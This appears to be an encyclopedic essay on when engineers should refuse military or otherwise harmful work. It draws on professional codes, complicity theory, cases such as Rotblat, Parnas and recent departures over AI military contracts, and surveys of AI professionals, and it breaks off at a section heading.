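# When engineers should refuse work they judge harmful, and who can afford to

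## What counts as refusing work on grounds of conscience?

Conscientious refusal means declining assigned or offered work because one judges it morally wrong, whether or not one leaves the job. Some soldiers and doctors can refuse under rules written for that purpose, but engineers have no such rules. Many of the best-known recent cases concern software that technology companies sell to armed forces. The people who write that software often did not choose military work.

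Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer who worked on speech transcription at Microsoft, had moved to its AI Platform group hoping to help build accessibility and translation products. In a 2025 email to colleagues, which appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft 50th Anniversary Copilot Event interrupted by protester*, she wrote that nobody had told her Microsoft would sell her work to the Israeli military, which would use it to "better target Palestinians". The Associated Press had reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft said it had supplied AI to the military but denied any use to harm people in Gaza, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. Aboussad and a colleague, Agrawal, protested openly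 at a company event. Microsoft dismissed both within days, citing "wilful misconduct, disobedience or wilful neglect of duty", according to Middle East Eye.

### What the definition leaves out

Interrupting an event and emailing colleagues are forms of protest. For someone in Aboussad's position, refusal would mean declining to write any more transcription code. People who object to their work often do several of these things in the same week, so it helps to distinguish protest from refusal.

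Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. It differs from refusal because an engineer can refuse a task without telling anyone why, or report a danger and carry on working. Civil disobedience is openly breaking a law in order to change a law or policy, usually while accepting the penalty. An engineer who turns down an assignment normally breaks no law and may not want to change anyone else's conduct. Aboussad's interruption was closer to a workplace form of civil disobedience than to refusal.

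Workers who strike over pay would willingly do the same work on better terms. If they instead stopped work until their employer cancelled a contract they thought immoral, they would be collectively refusing on grounds of conscience. Dislike is harder for an outsider to distinguish from conscience, since an engineer may find a project both wrong and tedious. A rough test is whether the engineer would still decline if the work were interesting, well run and better paid.

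A refusal can meet the definition even if the refuser is mistaken, and whatever kind of harm they fear. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Sofia Liguori, who left Google's AI laboratory over its current contracts with the United States and Israel, with researchers who quit because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate whom *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) offers to students as an example, left the AI company Anthropic over fears of the second kind. Liguori and Coxon both meet the definition, as would an engineer who believes in national defence but declines to build surveillance tools for a rival state.

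### Forms of refusal, from cheap to costly

Refusing work carries the least risk before an engineer has a job to lose. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, included a survey question about objections to military work. Respondents could say that it did not concern them, or that they had a slight concern and would avoid teams that directly supply a military contract. A stronger answer also ruled out teams that might contribute to one indirectly, and the strongest ruled out any company that provides anything under military contracts. The mildest objection would probably not have kept an applicant from taking a job like Aboussad's, because a transcription team supplies the military only indirectly.

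Asking for a transfer is riskier for the engineer, because it reveals the objection to managers. *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment* considers such a request. It is an opinion on a model case from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). In the case, "Engineer Z" works on equipment for moving and loading live munitions. The equipment is meant to prevent accidents among the crew and get weapons into combat faster. Engineer Z offers to finish the project and asks to move afterwards to a team that does no munitions work.

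Refusing a single task causes conflict sooner, because someone still has to do the work. The same opinion cites an earlier case in which Wasser, an engineer intern, refused to design lawn irrigation for a resort in a semi-arid region. The board held that Wasser could refuse out of personal conviction, but warned of serious career trouble if the firm disagreed. It also thought Wasser would do more good by taking the task and proposing a less wasteful design. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes how such a dispute tends to escalate. The employee voices a concern, which is sometimes enough to change the request. If it isn't, the employer replies that this is the job. The employee then gives way or objects again, and a second objection may bring a threat of dismissal.

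Others refuse openly and together. After the 2016 US presidential election, almost 3,000 technology workers signed the Never Again pledge, promising not to help build government databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin, and to resign if necessary (*Conscientious objector tech workers*). They were refusing work that no one had yet given them. A petition against a contract is weaker. About 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the company's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*), but an employee who signs a protest and keeps doing the work has objected without refusing.

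A person who resigns gives up their salary, but leaving quietly at least protects their name with future employers. Staff at Google DeepMind feared that criticism would damage their careers, according to the Hebrew-language report *Google Deepens Its Ties with the Military, and Its AI Researchers Leave in Protest* (Wolman, 2026). Someone who leaves quietly can still speak later. Laura Nolan led a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure when she learned in late 2017 of Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI. She left in 2018 after nine years at the company, and Internet Health Report (2022) interviewed her about it when she was a volunteer with the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

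Public resignation usually comes at the end of a longer dispute. Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai, a New York AI company, in 2017, and found two years later that its work on Maven might lead to autonomous weapons. Fortune (2019) reports that in January 2019 she wrote to the chief executive on behalf of a group of employees to ask how the technology would be used. In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, she says he answered that he was willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to the government. She resigned, and both her letter and an essay on her reasons became public. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes months of appeals to senior managers before he left in 2026. Liguori began what Biddle calls a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday, the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026. She resigned in October with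 a letter to her colleagues.

This order of costs is only approximate. Aboussad never resigned, and she lost her job faster than most people who do.

### Soldiers and doctors

In 2019 a former Google research scientist described himself in the *New York Times* as a conscientious objector. The term usually refers to people who refuse military service. *Conscientious objector tech workers* notes that some countries let objectors do alternative service and many do not. Under US draft law, applicants must convince a board that their belief is sincere, and those who refuse to serve in uniform at all must do a period of civilian work in the national interest. All applicants must also oppose all war. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the denial of exemption to men who objected only to the war in Vietnam.

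Most engineers in the cases above would not meet that last requirement, because they objected to a particular customer, contract or weapon. Several had worked contentedly at the same company until they heard about it.

Medicine is a closer match because a doctor can be exempted from a particular procedure without objecting to medicine in general. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff decline to take part in an abortion on grounds of conscience, unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, also expects objectors to tell patients that they can see someone else, and to help arrange it if the patient cannot. This is meant to keep patients from suffering because of a doctor's objection. Not every country asks objectors to refer patients, and some doctors regard referral as complicity,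 meaning moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out.

Engineers have no general equivalent of the exemptions for conscripts and doctors. A conscript cannot resign, so without an exemption they must obey or be punished. An engineer can leave, and employers can treat that as the remedy. A doctor declines a defined act for an identifiable patient, and a regulator with power over the whole profession can set terms for that. A software engineer may contribute one component to a product with thousands of customers, so it is not obvious which tasks an exemption would cover, and no regulator is in a position to decide. Referral also works less well for engineers. It gives patients access to treatment they need, whereas an engineer who hands a targeting system to a willing colleague has helped to complete the thing they objected to.

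Engineer Z's offer to finish the current project in exchange for different work later looks like an attempt to improvise such a bargain. The NSPE board approved of the offer and repeated an earlier finding that following one's conscience is "a fundamental human right". But the board placed no matching duty on the firm. It concluded that if the firm cannot accommodate the request, Engineer Z "will likely be compelled to resign and find employment elsewhere". Employment and discrimination law protect some refusals in some places, but not because the person refusing is an engineer.

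### What the professional codes require

Three codes come up most often in these disputes. ACM (2018), the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote its code for anyone who works in computing. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers a wide range of technical fields. NSPE last revised its code in July 2019. Their operative words are these:

| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
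| Harm | "Avoid harm"; where harm is intentional, "ensure that the harm is ethically justified" | "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" |
| Reporting | "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" | If overruled where life or property is in danger, "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate" |
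| Declining work | The professional's own ethical judgment is to be "the final guide" on whether to take an assignment | No provision for moral objections | "withdraw from further service on the project" if the client insists on plans that breach engineering standards |

All three codes are firmer about reporting danger than about declining work. The NSPE code requires engineers to withdraw when plans are substandard, but a well-engineered munitions loader can meet every applicable standard. The code also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers. IEEE members promise to take on only tasks for which they are qualified, or to disclose their limitations, but that promise concerns skill rather than conscience.

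ACM goes furthest. The sentence in the table comes from a principle about competence, but that principle also calls for professionals to evaluate whether an assignment is advisable. Elsewhere, ACM says that if misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". None of this bans weapons work. ACM defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", so an engineer who thinks a weapon is just could argue that the code allows building it. In a classroom exercise in the same booklet, a programmer writing guidance software for a bomb argues that the code permits the intended harm and that rough accuracy is good enough. Students then search the code for principles that complicate this view.

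ACM's clearest statement on refusal itself is a fictional case, *Automated Active Response Weaponry*. A maker of autonomous vehicles agrees to add lethal force to its products, and several engineers resign in protest. They plan to speak out, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM judges that the engineers would be right to go public, but that the lawsuit is also justified and they must accept the consequences.

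These codes bind members of the societies that wrote them. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics rules on complaints, and under the ACM code a reported breach may result in "remedial action". IEEE changed its procedures for complaints, appeals and sanctions in April 2021 (*IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations*, The Institute, 2021). A developer expelled by either society can keep writing software, because most software jobs require neither membership nor a licence.

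A building project may need a licensed engineer's seal on its drawings, so an engineer who withholds the seal can hold up the work until another licensed engineer agrees to sign. State boards can revoke the licence of an engineer who seals work they should not. Software teams rarely have such a signature to withhold. The council that writes US engineering licence exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after few people had taken it.

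Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer's response to the new ACM code: "Now I know what to tell my boss". But a boss who isn't an ACM member hasn't agreed to the code. IEEE members do promise not to retaliate against people who report violations of its code, but they make that promise as individuals, and it doesn't mention people who decline the work.

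## Is there a duty to refuse harmful work?

The professional codes leave most engineers free to build things they believe harmful, so the case for a duty to refuse needs another basis. If engineers have a duty to refuse, and not just permission, they do wrong by carrying on. The four main arguments for such a duty are based on complicity, professional role, integrity and promises. This section assumes for now that the engineer is right that the work would help bring about a serious wrong, though colleagues and employers often dispute this.

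### Complicity

Engineers rarely fire the weapon or detain the suspect themselves. The complicity argument links them to the people who do:

1. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to someone else's serious wrong without a good enough justification.
2. An engineer who builds a tool for a wrongful use, and knows of that use, contributes to the wrong.
3. Sometimes nothing justifies the contribution.
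4. In those cases the engineer ought to decline the work.

The claim about contribution is hard to make precise in a large organisation, where thousands of people may work on a system that would exist without any one of them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), denies that this excuses them. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out Kutz's central principle that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference" they make. Kutz links people to what others do through a participatory intention, meaning a person's intention to do their part in something a group does. For example, if one friend buys the wine and another the cheese, both can say that they had a picnic.

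Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains Kutz's principle through the Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. A single airman may not have changed the number of dead, but we would think badly of one who said he therefore didn't care what had happened. Levine says the airmen owe regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, among other things. These all come after the event, so the principle identifies who must answer for a wrong but doesn't quite establish that they should have refused beforehand. Still, it would be odd for the airmen to owe regret for joining in if they had no reason to stay out.

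Kutz's own examples are closer to engineering. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz counts him as complicit, even if he doubts the company's aims, because he keeps contributing to its work. Another is Miriam, a university researcher with pacifist leanings. The US Defense Department funds her research, which will probably be used in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not sincerely believe otherwise.

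Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, since some people are good enough at self-deception to believe it comfortably. She would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for. That is a better test for someone whose whole laboratory serves one purpose, but it gives a less definite result for the designer of control modules, whose employer also makes washing machines.

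Lawson (2013) widens Kutz's principle, arguing that people deserve blame for collective harms they knowingly take part in. On that view, a large company with one wrongful contract may have tens of thousands of blameworthy employees. If so, the useful question is how much each contributes.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin have worked out the most detailed answer. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, which must be causal or at least potentially causal. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, and people whose involvement has no causal effect are less. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives technical examples. A researcher who improves face recognition contributes to later abuses but may not deserve blame. Consultants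 who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers. Reagle also sets out Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame a complicit person deserves. RF is their responsibility, which depends on how freely they acted and whether they knew they were contributing and that the act was wrong. BF is the badness of the wrong itself. CF is the size of their contribution, including how central, how close to the harm and how reversible it was. SP is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

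Responsibility multiplies both halves of the sum, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame. An engineer who dislikes what the customer is doing has an SP of zero but can still bear blame through the first half, so "I don't support what they use it for" is an incomplete defence. Nobody has units for these quantities, and the formula is best read as a guide to how the considerations interact.

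Lepora and Goodin think that complicity gives a person "a case to answer", and that the answer may be a good one. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Complicity creates a duty to refuse only when the person has no adequate answer.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

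The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, even though he found the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon "abhorrent" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*). He had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. He added that he never envisaged using the Allied bomb, even against the Germans (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

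In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes how that reasoning failed. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day on the Allied side, and Rotblat saw the remark as a betrayal. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

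Before Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the reported conversations were made up. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues did not hear the moral case from him when it might have mattered to them.

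In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, although fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for many others. Rotblat later collected their reasons for staying. Most often they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

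Curiosity is a poor justification for helping to build an atomic bomb. Saving lives by shortening a war could be a good one, if the bomb would in fact do that, so the complicity argument does not show that everyone who stayed was wrong. Rotblat himself wrote forty years later that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

### The duties of an engineer's role

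Another argument starts from what people take on when they become engineers:

1. The public cannot judge most technical dangers for itself and relies on engineers to do so.
2. People who practise engineering accept a duty to protect the public in return.
3. Helping with a project that endangers people who have no way of knowing about it breaches that duty.
4. Engineers must therefore decline such projects.

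The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis held that engineers should not take part in projects that lower public safety unless information about the danger is generally available. This view suits a profession whose societies had recently strengthened their codes. *Engineering Ethics* records that in the mid-1970s almost all engineering societies replaced a promise of "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public with a duty to hold its safety "paramount".

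Rulings by NSPE's ethics board make this duty more specific. In one case, the board said an engineer should raise a possible danger in a report for regulators and the public, and should withdraw if the client would not agree. NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer* cites a 1965 case in which a group of engineers thought a product was unsafe. The board found them "ethically justified" in refusing to work on it, while recognising that they would probably lose their jobs. That finding permits refusal but does not require it. The board was stricter with a government engineer who had to decide on a permit. It ruled that withdrawing from the project would have been unethical because the engineer had to stay and refuse to issue the permit.

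These rulings suit unsafe products better than weapons. A bomb that works as designed may not endanger the public that a national engineering society has in mind, and a government may announce its weapons programmes openly, which would satisfy Kipnis. *Canons Against Cannons* calls the focus on public safety inadequate and proposes social justice as the profession's central aim. An engineer could refuse far more work on that basis. But a role can only bind people to duties that the profession has adopted, and no major engineering code makes social justice the central aim.

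Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the duty to blow the whistle comes from complicity. People who work voluntarily for an organisation, he says, should disclose serious wrongdoing if their work would otherwise contribute to it. The usual theory instead justifies disclosure by the harm it prevents. Davis argues that this theory does not fit the facts, because whistleblowers often fail to prevent any harm, often expose wrongs that involve no physical danger, and make greater sacrifices than people normally owe to strangers. Defenders of the usual theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and standard cases such as the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

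If Davis is right, his reasoning applies even more directly to refusal, because stopping work usually ends the engineer's contribution without breaching any confidence. But software an engineer has already delivered keeps running after the engineer leaves, so refusing further work may not be enough, and something like Davis's duty to disclose could remain.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas refused work for reasons that came almost entirely from his professional role. He had advised the US military for more than a decade, and the Pentagon offered him $1,000 a day to join a panel on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). SDI, which critics called Star Wars, was President Reagan's plan for a system that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas resigned from the panel within two months.

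*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight essays Parnas submitted with his resignation. He wrote that his conclusions did not come from politics or from any objection to weapons in general. He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either would look like, and would have to run on a network the enemy might already have damaged. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers normally make military software reliable by correcting it in the field, but a nuclear attack would be over too quickly for that. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever justifiably trust the system, and that nuclear weapons would therefore remain as much of a threat as before.

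Parnas's objection to Reagan's missile shield was moral as well as technical. The introduction to an interview with him, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), reports that he thought the public was being misled and did not want to "participate in that fraud". Scientists who knew the shield wasn't real had told him that the programme was good for their laboratories. *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) calls the programme a violation of professional responsibility. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out and was surprised to keep them.

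He was never against all military work. He had led a project to rewrite a fighter jet's navigation and weapon delivery software, and he thought more precise weapons could be an improvement if they spared people who were not fighting. In the interview, he ruled out nuclear weapons for any country, but not all weapons.

A refusal of this kind is only as sound as the expertise behind it. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), the computer scientist John McCarthy disputed Parnas's technical judgment. If McCarthy was right, there was no fraud to avoid. Parnas at least published his essays instead of resigning quietly, so other specialists could check his reasoning.

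### George the chemist

The best-known argument from integrity comes from Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, and cannot find work. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that if George declines, the job will go to someone keener, who would push the research further.

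A utilitarian would normally tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would advance more slowly. Williams thinks this overlooks that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that our deepest commitments are part of who we are. If George takes the job, developing chemical weapons becomes his own project, not just something he might have slowed down. He therefore has a reason to refuse even if accepting would have better consequences.

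Williams's complaint was that utilitarians must treat their own deepest commitments as one more item in the total. He did not offer George as proof that utilitarianism gives the wrong answer. In a second case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

So integrity gives George a reason to refuse the job, and perhaps a permission, but probably not a duty. A chemist who didn't mind chemical weapons would have no such reason, and one whose life's commitment was national defence would have the same kind of reason to accept. Commitments also sometimes have to give way. A doctor committed to never working on Sundays should still treat the victims of a Sunday train crash, and a man who refuses work on principle while his children suffer may be putting his self-image ahead of their welfare.

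*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how refusal can feel. Turner recalls that when Google signed its Pentagon contract in 2026, he could not do any more work: "My brain said 'no.'" His argument about what other people should have done rests on their having given their word, not on that feeling.

### Promises already made

In July 2018, AI researchers and companies published a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. According to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals signed it. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders also signed, Fortune (2018) reported, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

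The 2026 contract reportedly contained "any lawful use" terms, meaning language that lets a government customer use an AI model for any purpose the law allows. Turner had campaigned inside the company against signing. His argument about the people who had made the pledge runs roughly as follows:

1. A pledge binds the person who makes it, even when keeping it is costly.
2. The signers pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons.
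3. Building AI for a company that sells it without restriction to a military that wants such weapons appears to be support.
4. Signers who stay must therefore explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say why they no longer hold it, or quit.

A signer could object that not forbidding autonomous weapons in the contract isn't the same as supporting them, and that a general-purpose model has many other military uses. This objection has some merit. It is also the kind of explanation Turner wants signers to give in public, so a signer who believes it has no reason to keep quiet.

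Renouncing the pledge is more awkward than Turner allows. Normally the person we made a promise to can release us from it. The signers made theirs to the public and to one another, and nobody can release them on behalf of all those people. A signer who openly withdraws is honest but may still be breaking a promise. Breaking it could be right if circumstances have changed enough, for instance if autonomous defences turned out to be the only protection for a city under drone attack. Even then, Turner's minimum requirement, that signers should not display the pledge while saying nothing, still holds.

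He also argues from consequences. If signers stay silent when their commitment is tested, others will take their next one less seriously. That is plausible, though signers would avoid much of the damage by publicly explaining their decision.

Dean had left Google by early August 2026, and no public evidence links his departure to the contract. The argument doesn't directly apply to people who never signed anything. An engineer who joined DeepMind partly because of its pledge made no promise, though they might reasonably feel that the company had made one to them. Signers of the Never Again pledge are more strictly bound than Turner's colleagues because they promised to resign if necessary.

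### Not taking part and preventing the harm

People often reply to all these arguments that refusing would not stop the project. Even if that is true, an engineer could still have a duty not to take part. The legal philosopher John Gardner starts from the idea that it would be best if nobody committed wrongs, and that anyone who can prevent some of them should. He then asks what follows if the wrongs will happen whatever one does. A duty not to contribute can still apply even when prevention is impossible, because it concerns the person's own conduct.

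The duties also fall on different people. If anyone able to stop an unjust bombing campaign ought to do so, that includes voters, journalists and officials, and how much each must do depends on their chances of success and the risks they would run. Only those who contribute can have a duty to stop contributing. Rotblat met that duty by leaving Los Alamos, although the project carried on and the United States used the bomb the following August. He later spent decades on prevention, through public campaigning and the Pugwash conferences of scientists. The government engineer with the permit is unusual because withholding approval would both keep the engineer from taking part in the wrong and obstruct it.

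### A test with four factors

Lepora and Goodin's formula is for judging people once a wrong has happened. An engineer has to decide before then, often with poor information, so a practical test needs to include probability. It also needs to take account of justifications like Rotblat's. Four questions cover most of what matters in the arguments above:

- How grave is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
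- How likely is it, given what the engineer knows or could easily find out?
- How close is the engineer's contribution to the harm, and how necessary?
- What alternatives exist, both for the engineer and for achieving whatever good the project does?

An engineer has to weigh the answers together. Engineers should refuse to help directly with a grave and likely harm unless the work prevents something worse. If their contribution is distant, the harm must be graver or more certain to require refusal. A smaller step is enough if it ends the contribution, so an engineer who can leave a project need not leave the company. Carrying on is harder to justify for someone who has made a promise or holds a position of public trust. The test leaves out what the engineer would lose by refusing, which may excuse someone for doing the work without making the work right.

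Suppose a company sells cloud services and AI to an army. Credible reports describe the army bombing family homes that the company's software recommended as targets, after a human check lasting a few seconds.

One employee writes the classifier that marks a building as a target. The reports suggest that people are already being killed, and her classifier's output is the last technical step before someone approves the strike. She might argue that a more accurate classifier would spare civilians. That would be a real justification if the army used the added accuracy to bomb fewer homes, but not if it used it to find more homes to bomb. She could insist on a higher threshold for marking a target and a proper human review. If the company or the army refuses, she has a duty to stop working on the classifier.

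A reliability engineer at the same company keeps its servers running for thousands of customers. He has read the same reports, and on Lawson's view his knowledge makes him a participant. But none of his ordinary tasks is specific to the bombing, and the same work keeps hospital records available, so the test does not require him to leave. If his manager asks him to build a separate data centre for the army, or to answer night calls when the targeting system fails, he would be contributing much more directly to the bombing. He should then ask for other work, and decline the assignment if he is not given any. This boundary also arises in practice, since Laura Nolan, who left Google over Project Maven, had also worked on cloud infrastructure.

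The third employee studies power grids, forecasting demand and detecting faults so that electricity companies can avoid blackouts. She has no duty to refuse her current work. She has the same employer as the classifier's author, but associating with a wrongdoer is different from contributing to the wrong, and people would lose something useful if she stopped. A model that finds a grid's weak points could also help an attacker choose which substations to destroy, but that is a remote possibility while nobody is asking for it. If the army started paying for her research and wanted a ranking of substations in another country, she could no longer truthfully say that she only works on power grids, and she would be in Miriam's position.

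## What if others do not agree that the work is harmful?

Engineers can have a duty to refuse harmful work only if they are right that it is harmful, and informed, sincere people often disagree about military projects. An engineer who refuses may misjudge how an army will use a system, or may predict the use correctly but wrongly think it unjust.

### What an engineer can see

Suppose an engineer trains a model to pick out vehicles in drone footage. She knows how often it makes mistakes, but she may not know whether analysts must confirm each sighting from a second source, who approves a strike, or what the army would do without the model. The army might rely instead on tired analysts who make more mistakes. If she assumes the worst and refuses, she may delay a model that would have spared civilians.

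Some evidence suggests that people who know more about military work think better of it. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports on a survey of AI professionals conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Respondents who were familiar with the US Department of Defense (DOD), or whose employers had done research for it, were more positive about such work than the rest. Familiarity may have removed unfounded fears. But people with strong objections would probably have avoided these employers, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

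Engineers who see only part of a project can also miss its harm. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of the DOD's calls for research proposals, argues that the label "basic research" helps academics avoid thinking of their work as serving lethal ends. The label does seem to reassure people, since most of the professionals Aiken and colleagues asked said they would be more willing to work on a DOD project if the money were for basic research only. An engineer who knows little about a project should therefore ask questions before accepting or refusing it.

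More facts won't settle every disagreement, because conscience itself can be mistaken. One student quoted in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* wrote that "Spying on others is a patriotic duty." Another might refuse on principle to build spyware, with equal conviction, and they cannot both be right. If a colleague disagrees after considering the same facts just as carefully, an engineer has some reason to be less confident, though philosophers disagree about how much less. But doubt doesn't always make it acceptable to go ahead. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a project will kill innocent people still has a strong reason to refuse it, unless it is also likely to save many.

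### The case that defence work is a duty

Some people in the industry think engineers ought to do military work. In 2026 Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, posted a 22-point manifesto drawn from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. According to Fortune (2026), the manifesto argues that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the United States, without which it could not have prospered, but that its best engineers have spent decades on apps and contributed little to defence. According to UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025), the book also warns that China and Russia are recruiting their brightest people for national projects.

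The claim that engineers owe their country something is the weaker part of this argument. Even if they do, they could meet that obligation by working on public health or schools, which Karp and Zamiska also count among the national challenges that technology firms neglect. And many engineers in Silicon Valley grew up and trained in other countries.

The warning about rivals is harder to answer. Refusing to build a weapon can also harm people, because a weaker army may fail to protect them. Engineers who object to military work may think mostly about the people their software could hurt, since they can trace that harm to themselves. Karp made a related argument in 2020, quoted by Aiken and colleagues, that a country that asks people to put themselves in harm's way has "a duty to give them what they need to do their job". This is persuasive for body armour or missile defences, which even an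 opponent of a particular war might want soldiers to have, but less so for a tool that tracks the population of an occupied city.

### What surveys of professionals have found

Several surveys have asked people in computing about military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, surveyed software engineers in 2021, and CSET later compared the results with those of its own survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger international survey, though 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

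| Survey | When | Respondents (response rate) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 machine learning researchers (17%) | Whether they opposed other researchers working on particular military uses | 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons; 6% strongly opposed work on logistics |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | 160 AI professionals in the US (4%) | Whether they felt "negative, neutral, or positive about working on an AI project" with DOD funding | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under 25% negative |
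| RAND | 2021 | 1,178 US software engineers (1.1%) | How comfortable they were with various military uses of AI | Most were comfortable with many uses; 71% were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers (7.6%) | "How should government funding for AI be changed in these areas?" | Much less enthusiasm for military AI than for health or education |
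| *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* | Published 2026 | 90 final-year students and recent graduates in Canada and the US (rate unknown) | Their view of their labour being used for military purposes | 48% had no concern; 30% had a concern or strong concern |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend. Someone may be comfortable with an army using AI but not want to build that AI, or may think military AI deserves no extra public money but still accept a job in it. The response rates are also low, and people with strong views may have been more or less likely than others to answer.

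Within each survey, though, the intended use clearly matters a great deal. Aiken and colleagues described one of five imaginary DOD contracts to each respondent. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those asked about giving American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat. Only about 20 people saw each of these versions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

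Respondents to the same survey gave moral reasons on both sides. In answers to open questions, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, as the best reason to work on a DOD project, and 59% mentioned causing harm as the best reason not to. When choosing drawbacks, far more picked discomfort with how the DOD might use their work than disagreement with its mission. Nearly 90% of participants in the RAND survey thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov. Few of these professionals were pacifists, so they probably disagree mostly about particular weapons and how far to trust the people using them.

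Engineers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. The students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* estimated that 17% of people in their field had a concern or strong concern about military use of their labour, but 30% of the students reported such a concern themselves. An engineer who objects to a project should take colleagues' arguments seriously, but colleagues' silence is poor evidence that they approve.

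### The democratic objection

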